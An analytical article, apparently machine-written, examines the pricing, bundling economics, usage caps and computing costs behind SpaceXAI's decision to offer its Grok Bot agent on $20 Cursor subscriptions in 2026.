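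In *What The X Subscription bundle means for developers*, Owen (2026) was more cautious, advising developers to keep their current plans until they could see exactly what each tier included. Owen relied on a TechCrunch report that did not give the usage caps. The advice was sensible, especially since complaints about reduced Grok Bot usage began later that month.

In late November, Cursor still listed the launch prices. New individuals and new teams could get Grok Bot from $30 a month, while existing Cursor Pro subscribers could keep it for $20. Companies on the old team plans still paid $40 for a Standard seat unless they had switched or were on an annual plan.

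## Why open a $300 product to $20 subscribers so quickly?

SpaceXAI intended from the first day to let more people use Grok Bot, but it doesn't appear to have explained why the entry price went as low as $20. The company had released other new products to its $300 plan first and to cheaper plans soon afterwards, which partly explains the move. Adding Grok Bot to existing plans also gave subscribers a reason to stay and others a reason to join. Whether that was worth the cost depends on how much of the weekly allowance subscribers used, which SpaceX has not disclosed.

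### What the company said

On launch day, Musk wrote on X that the company would expand the Grok Bot test after fixing the early beta's basic problems and releasing Grok 4.6 later that week, according to 龙's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*. Musk didn't mention a price or say which plans would come next.

Grok 4.6 came out the following day. When SpaceXAI announced the first expansion on 21 August, it wrote that people who had tried Grok Bot "were surprised at how easy it was to start" and had found Bots sharper than "other AI tools". It didn't name a competitor, list any fixes or mention costs.

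The merger may also have affected the timing. On SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August, shareholders asked what products the company and Cursor would make together. Musk postponed the subject, saying the acquisition hadn't closed and the company didn't want to "jump the gun" with regulators (transcript, SpaceX, 2026). Competition law limits how closely two companies can coordinate before they merge, especially on prices. Both expansions to cheaper plans came after the merger closed, although the companies had been able to launch Grok Bot together before then.

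On the same call, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, looked forward to "a combined sales capability" with Cursor. This hints at selling the companies' products together, but she said it before Grok Bot launched. The other explanations for the $20 price are inferences from what the company did.

### Starting small to find faults

A high initial price limits the number of users while a company looks for faults. Suppose one job in a thousand goes wrong. If 5,000 people each give Grok Bot ten jobs a day, 50 jobs go wrong, and the staff can look into each one. With 500,000 people, 5,000 jobs go wrong every day. Bots can send mail and spend money, so some of those mistakes would be expensive.

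Grok Bot had early problems. On launch day, a SuperGrok Heavy subscriber complained on X that the system didn't recognise their subscription, as 龙 reported. Cursor rewrote its account-linking rules ten days later, on the day of the first expansion. Cursor's staff had been testing the product since late June under the code name "Sand", but they might not have run into a problem with a customer's Grok subscription.

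Grok Build followed the same path in May, reaching all SuperGrok and X Premium+ subscribers 11 days after its launch on the $300 plan, according to The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026). Grok Bot took 15 days. In April, the company had also limited a test version of its Grok 4.3 model to the $300 plan, according to Doolpa's *xAI Ships Grok 4.3 Beta Quietly* (2026).

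Early access was part of what Heavy subscribers paid for. A July 2025 screenshot on Willison's blog (2026) lists "Early access to new features" among the plan's benefits. On that view, $300 was the price of a plan whose subscribers get new products first, not the price of Grok Bot itself.

A company may also start with a high price to earn more from its keenest customers, as publishers do with hardback books, but this doesn't fit Grok Bot very well. The $20 plan arrived within a month of launch, so someone who bought a $300 plan just for Grok Bot needed to pay the higher price only once. Musk had also said on launch day that access would widen, which gave people a reason to wait.

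Two weeks is long enough to find login failures and overloaded servers, but rarer or less visible faults can take longer. Grok Build spent 11 days on the $300 plan before its wider release. Only in mid-July, seven weeks after that release, did users discover that running it in a folder could upload the whole folder to the company's cloud storage. Willison quotes a user who ran it in their home directory and saw it upload their SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and their password manager's database. The company disabled the uploads, and Musk promised to delete the data.

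A staged release therefore explains the order in which the plans got access and much of the speed. It fits Musk's launch-day post better than any other explanation. But it doesn't explain why SpaceXAI included the $20 Cursor plan when it could have stopped at SuperGrok for $30 or Cursor Pro+ for $60.

### Pressure from rival agents

SpaceXAI had reason to hurry. In May, Musk acknowledged that the company lagged behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and an executive told staff to bring Grok up to Claude's level, according to Çelebi. By August, AI companies were also competing over office work, and The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* describes the launch as part of that competition. One of the first reactions on X was to ask whether Grok Bot was the same as ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents for office tasks.

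The company had used price to compete before. When it released Grok 4.5 in July, Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Opus is one of Anthropic's strongest models. The next version, Grok 4.6, still trailed Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which gave the company a stronger reason to offer more for the money.

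The best-known moves by rivals came too late to have prompted the August change. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had launched its personal agents, called Dots, on more expensive plans in September and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse in a month and a half, which suggests that it launched in early September.

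| Date (2026) | Rival product | Could it have prompted the $20 price on 26 August? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 August | ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork already exist | Yes |
| Early September | Meta launches Muse | Only if SpaceXAI saw it coming |
| September | OpenAI launches Dots on its more expensive plans | Only if SpaceXAI saw it coming |
| 2 December | OpenAI opens Dots to $20 subscribers | No |

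OpenAI also started with its more expensive plans, but took two to three months to reach $20. If either company followed the other on price, it was OpenAI, but OpenAI may not have been reacting to Grok Bot, since Fortune described the December change as part of its fight with Muse. The matching $20 prices don't show which agent is better value, because that depends on how much work each allowance covers.

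Being early could matter more for Grok Bot than for an ordinary chatbot. A Bot remembers a user's preferences, runs their routines and is signed in to their accounts, so a user who switches to another agent has to set all that up again. SpaceXAI could therefore gain from reaching $20 subscribers before its rivals did, even if it earned little from them at first. This motive is plausible, but no public statement or document confirms it.

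### Why sell it as part of a bundle?

SpaceXAI added Grok Bot to plans that people bought for coding or for the Grok chatbot, rather than selling it separately for $20. A seller might do this because selling two products together can earn more than selling them apart when customers value them differently, as Adams and Yellen showed in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (1976).

Suppose a developer would pay $20 a month for Cursor and $5 for Grok Bot, and an office worker would pay the reverse.

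| | Value of Cursor | Value of Grok Bot | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| Office worker | $5 | $20 | $25 |

If the seller prices the products separately, it earns the most by charging $20 for each. The developer buys Cursor, the office worker buys Grok Bot, and the seller earns $40. Charging $5 for each would sell both products to both people but earn only $20. A $25 bundle also sells both products to both people, and earns $50. Both customers value the pair at $25, though they value each product differently, so the seller can charge that price without losing either.

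Bundling works best when an extra user costs nothing. Suppose Cursor costs nothing to serve but each Grok Bot user costs *c* dollars a month. With separate prices, only the office worker uses Grok Bot, and the profit is 40 − *c*. With the bundle, both customers use it, and the profit is 50 − 2*c*. The bundle earns more only when *c* is below $10. If *c* is $2, the bundle earns $46 and separate prices earn $38, but if *c* is $15, the bundle earns $20 and separate prices earn $25.

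Adams and Yellen also pointed out that a bundle can give people something they value at less than it costs to provide. That is true of the developer's Grok Bot when *c* is above $5. The seller would then earn more, about 45 − *c*, by offering Cursor alone for just under $20 alongside the $25 bundle. SpaceXSI moved some way towards this in October, when it introduced an $8 plan with limited Cursor access and no Grok Bot.

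*Bundling Information Goods*, a 1999 paper by Bakos and Brynjolfsson, extended the idea to large bundles of digital products. Suppose the amounts people would pay for each product are spread evenly between $0 and $20, and what a person would pay for one product is unrelated to what they would pay for another. The best price for a product sold alone is $10. Half the people buy it, so it earns an average of $5 per person. In a large bundle, a person's high and low values tend to balance out, so almost everyone values the bundle at close to $10 per product. The seller can charge slightly less than that and sell to nearly everyone, which almost doubles its revenue.

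Costs can reverse this result too. If each product costs the seller $9 per user, the large bundle earns at most about $1 per person for each product, while separate sales at $14.50 earn about $1.50. Software and recorded music cost almost nothing to copy, so they suit large bundles. Grok Bot suits them less because every job uses computing time.

The August expansion also differed from the textbook case because Cursor Pro stayed at $20. The developer in the example already paid that much, so adding Grok Bot cost the seller *c* and brought in no extra money from them. The extra revenue came from the office worker, who would not have paid $20 for Cursor alone but would pay that for both products. The seller's profit rose by 20 − 2*c*, so the change again paid off only when *c* was below $10.

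If there were nine existing developers for every new office worker, the gain would be 20 − 10*c*, so it would be positive only if the average cost stayed below $2. This ratio matters because Cursor already had many programmers. But a programmer who never opens Grok Bot costs SpaceX almost nothing, and one who likes it may keep a subscription they would otherwise have cancelled.

The October plans were closer to the textbook bundle. SpaceXSI charged new customers $30 for a larger set of products and said the new subscription cost about as much as a comparable plan for just one of them had. That fits both Shotwell's August remark and Smith's outside interpretation that SpaceX wanted to send customers a single bill.

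### How the weekly allowance limits the cost

The weekly allowance lets a seller include an expensive service in a cheap bundle. Suppose nine out of ten subscribers use $4 worth of computing a month, and the tenth would use $200 without a limit. The average cost would be $23.60 per subscriber, more than a $20 plan brings in. If the seller caps included usage at $40 a month, the average falls to $7.60, below the $10 threshold in the earlier example, and the nine light users never reach the limit.

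Once a heavy user reaches the limit, the seller doesn't have to provide more work for the same $20. A lower tier with a small allowance can also attract light users while giving some Ultra subscribers a reason not to switch. If a subscriber does move from Ultra to Pro, SpaceX loses $180 a month and needs nine new Pro subscribers to make it up.

A usage limit prevents losses only if it is low enough, though. A rough estimate from one subscriber's dashboard put Cursor Pro's original allowance at about $870 a month at list prices. Even if Grok Bot cost SpaceX only a tenth of the list price to run, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost $87 a month. So the limit capped the loss on each $20 subscriber, but SpaceX still relied on most subscribers using far less than their allowance.

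### Did Grok Bot become cheaper to run?

Musk had linked the expansion to Grok 4.6, but a cut in the model's list price does not explain the lower entry price. SpaceXSI's release notes give the same price per token for Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August.

SpaceXAI attributed Grok 4.6's improvement to longer supplementary training, better engineering data and more reinforcement learning, according to 9to5Mac. These changes could make a Bot more reliable without making each token cheaper, but a job could still cost less if the model needed fewer steps to finish it.

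In the earlier example of a long conversation, each step adds 1,500 tokens and the model re-reads everything before it. At list prices, not counting output, a 40-step job would cost about $0.71 and a 30-step job about $0.42. Removing a quarter of the steps cuts the cost by 41% because the last steps re-read the most text and so are the most expensive. SpaceXAI did not publish how many steps Grok Bot needed with each model, so it's unclear whether the company saved a similar amount.

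SpaceXAI doubled the included Grok 4.6 usage for Cursor and Grok Build users during the model's first week. That could mean the company had spare computing power, but it could also have been an ordinary launch promotion.

### Did SpaceX have computers to spare?

SpaceX was adding computing capacity quickly. It had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, up from 1 gigawatt three months earlier and 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier, and it expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Musk estimated on the August call that SpaceX would use about 10% of its capacity to train Grok. The rest would be used to run models or rented to other companies.

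But other companies wanted that capacity. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the first Colossus data centre, as Willison noted. Google had also signed up. SpaceX told investors that it expected demand to stay ahead of supply, and that its new spending on computing paid for itself in less than a year. Even if SpaceX already owned the computers that ran Grok Bot, using them meant giving up the money it could have earned by renting them out.

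SpaceX had a profitable alternative to running Bots for $20 subscribers, and the Anthropic contract gives a rough idea of what it gives up. Spread over about 325,000 GPUs, the $1.25 billion a month comes to roughly $3,850 per GPU, or a little over $5 an hour. At that rate, $20 a month would pay for less than four hours on one GPU. The actual rate per GPU may be lower because the contract covers other capacity too, and a single GPU can serve many people at once.

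That alternative may have been less attractive in August than it was later. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said on the 4 August call that some of the Google and Anthropic deals would start to ramp up later that quarter or in October. SpaceX had also signed $6.7 billion of new contracts over six months, starting in October. If some computers were idle in August until those customers needed them, giving Grok Bot users more computing time cost SpaceX little. Those customers would have been using more of the capacity by late October, when SpaceXSI reduced Grok Bot usage.

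This is a guess based on the dates. SpaceX has not linked the two events, and Musk blamed the cut on the high cost of serving Grok Bot. Both explanations could be true, because capacity costs more to use when another customer is willing to pay for it.

### Could SpaceX afford to lose money on it?

SpaceX was already spending heavily on AI. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report on the prospectus. The AI business was still losing money in the second quarter of 2026, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. SpaceX as a whole burned $16 billion in cash that quarter, mostly because of its data centres, according to The Information.

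| Quarter (2026) | AI revenue | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.82 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second | $2.56 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third | $7.56 billion | $16.4 billion |

The third-quarter revenue figure comes from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), and the spending figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). AI brought in more revenue than SpaceX's other businesses combined that quarter, and the company moved from an operating loss to an operating profit of $2.79 billion.

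Renting out computers accounted for much of the earlier growth. New contracts added $1.6 billion to AI revenue in the second quarter. One customer provided about $1.5 billion, or 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* took that customer to be Anthropic. The third-quarter total also included Cursor, Grok and X, so it doesn't show how much Grok Bot earned. SpaceX doesn't appear to have published how many people use Grok Bot. The nearest figure is Grok's 117 million monthly users, but it predates Grok Bot and includes many people who paid nothing.

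Revenue from $20 subscriptions is small compared with these sums. A million new Cursor Pro subscribers would bring in $60 million a quarter, less than 1% of third-quarter AI revenue. Losing $30 a month on each of them would cost $90 million a quarter, about 3% of SpaceX's operating profit. The company could have afforded that for a while if it expected those subscribers to stay or to buy more expensive plans.

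If a million Pro subscribers had all used their full allowance, they would have used about $2.6 billion of Grok Bot a quarter at list prices, nearly as much as SpaceX's entire operating profit. The true cost would probably have been much lower, but with that much potential use, SpaceX had to care how much the average subscriber used.

### Was $20 a temporary subsidy?

If the $20 price was subsidised, it didn't cover Grok Bot's share of the running costs, and SpaceX accepted the loss to win customers, intending to raise the price or reduce the allowance later. Much of what followed fits this pattern. SpaceXSI raised the entry price for new customers to $30 in October and reduced usage later that month, and in November Musk said that costs had been too high relative to revenue.

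The case against it is that not all subscribers use their full allowance. If most were like the forum user who never used more than about 5% of a week's allowance, SpaceX could have offered a generous allowance on a $20 plan without losing money on the average subscriber.

SpaceX's monthly cost per Pro subscriber depends mostly on two unknown numbers: the average share of the allowance that subscribers use, and SpaceX's cost as a share of the list price. For an allowance worth $870 a month at list prices, the monthly cost per subscriber would be as follows, excluding the cloud computer.

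| Average share of allowance used | Cost is 10% of list price | Cost is 25% of list price | Cost is 50% of list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 | $4 | $9 |
| 5% | $4 | $11 | $22 |
| 20% | $17 | $44 | $87 |

The $20 subscription covers the cost in six of the nine cases, but it also has to pay for Cursor's coding tools. If half of it goes to those, the remaining $10 covers Grok Bot's cost in only four cases. The same usage can therefore look profitable or unprofitable depending on how SpaceX divides the subscription between products. Musk didn't explain how the company counted Grok Bot's revenue, which makes the November statement harder to interpret.

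The October cut is stronger evidence than the statement alone. Reducing an allowance saves money only on subscribers who would otherwise have used more than the new limit. If SpaceXSI made the cut to control costs, as Musk suggested, heavy users must have accounted for a substantial part of those costs. That weakens the argument that light use made the original allowance affordable, at least across all the plans. The cut doesn't show that Cursor Pro itself lost money, because the heaviest users may have been on Ultra or SuperGrok Heavy.

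Usage figures for each plan would largely answer the question, especially if SpaceX also disclosed what it pays to run Grok and what it pays Anthropic when a Bot uses Claude. Sign-ups and cancellations would help show the motive. If many people joined for Grok Bot after 26 August and left when the allowance shrank, the low price would have mainly attracted people who wanted cheap computing. If they stayed, or if existing Cursor subscribers became less likely to cancel, the bundle would have been worth something to SpaceX even if it lost money on Grok Bot itself.
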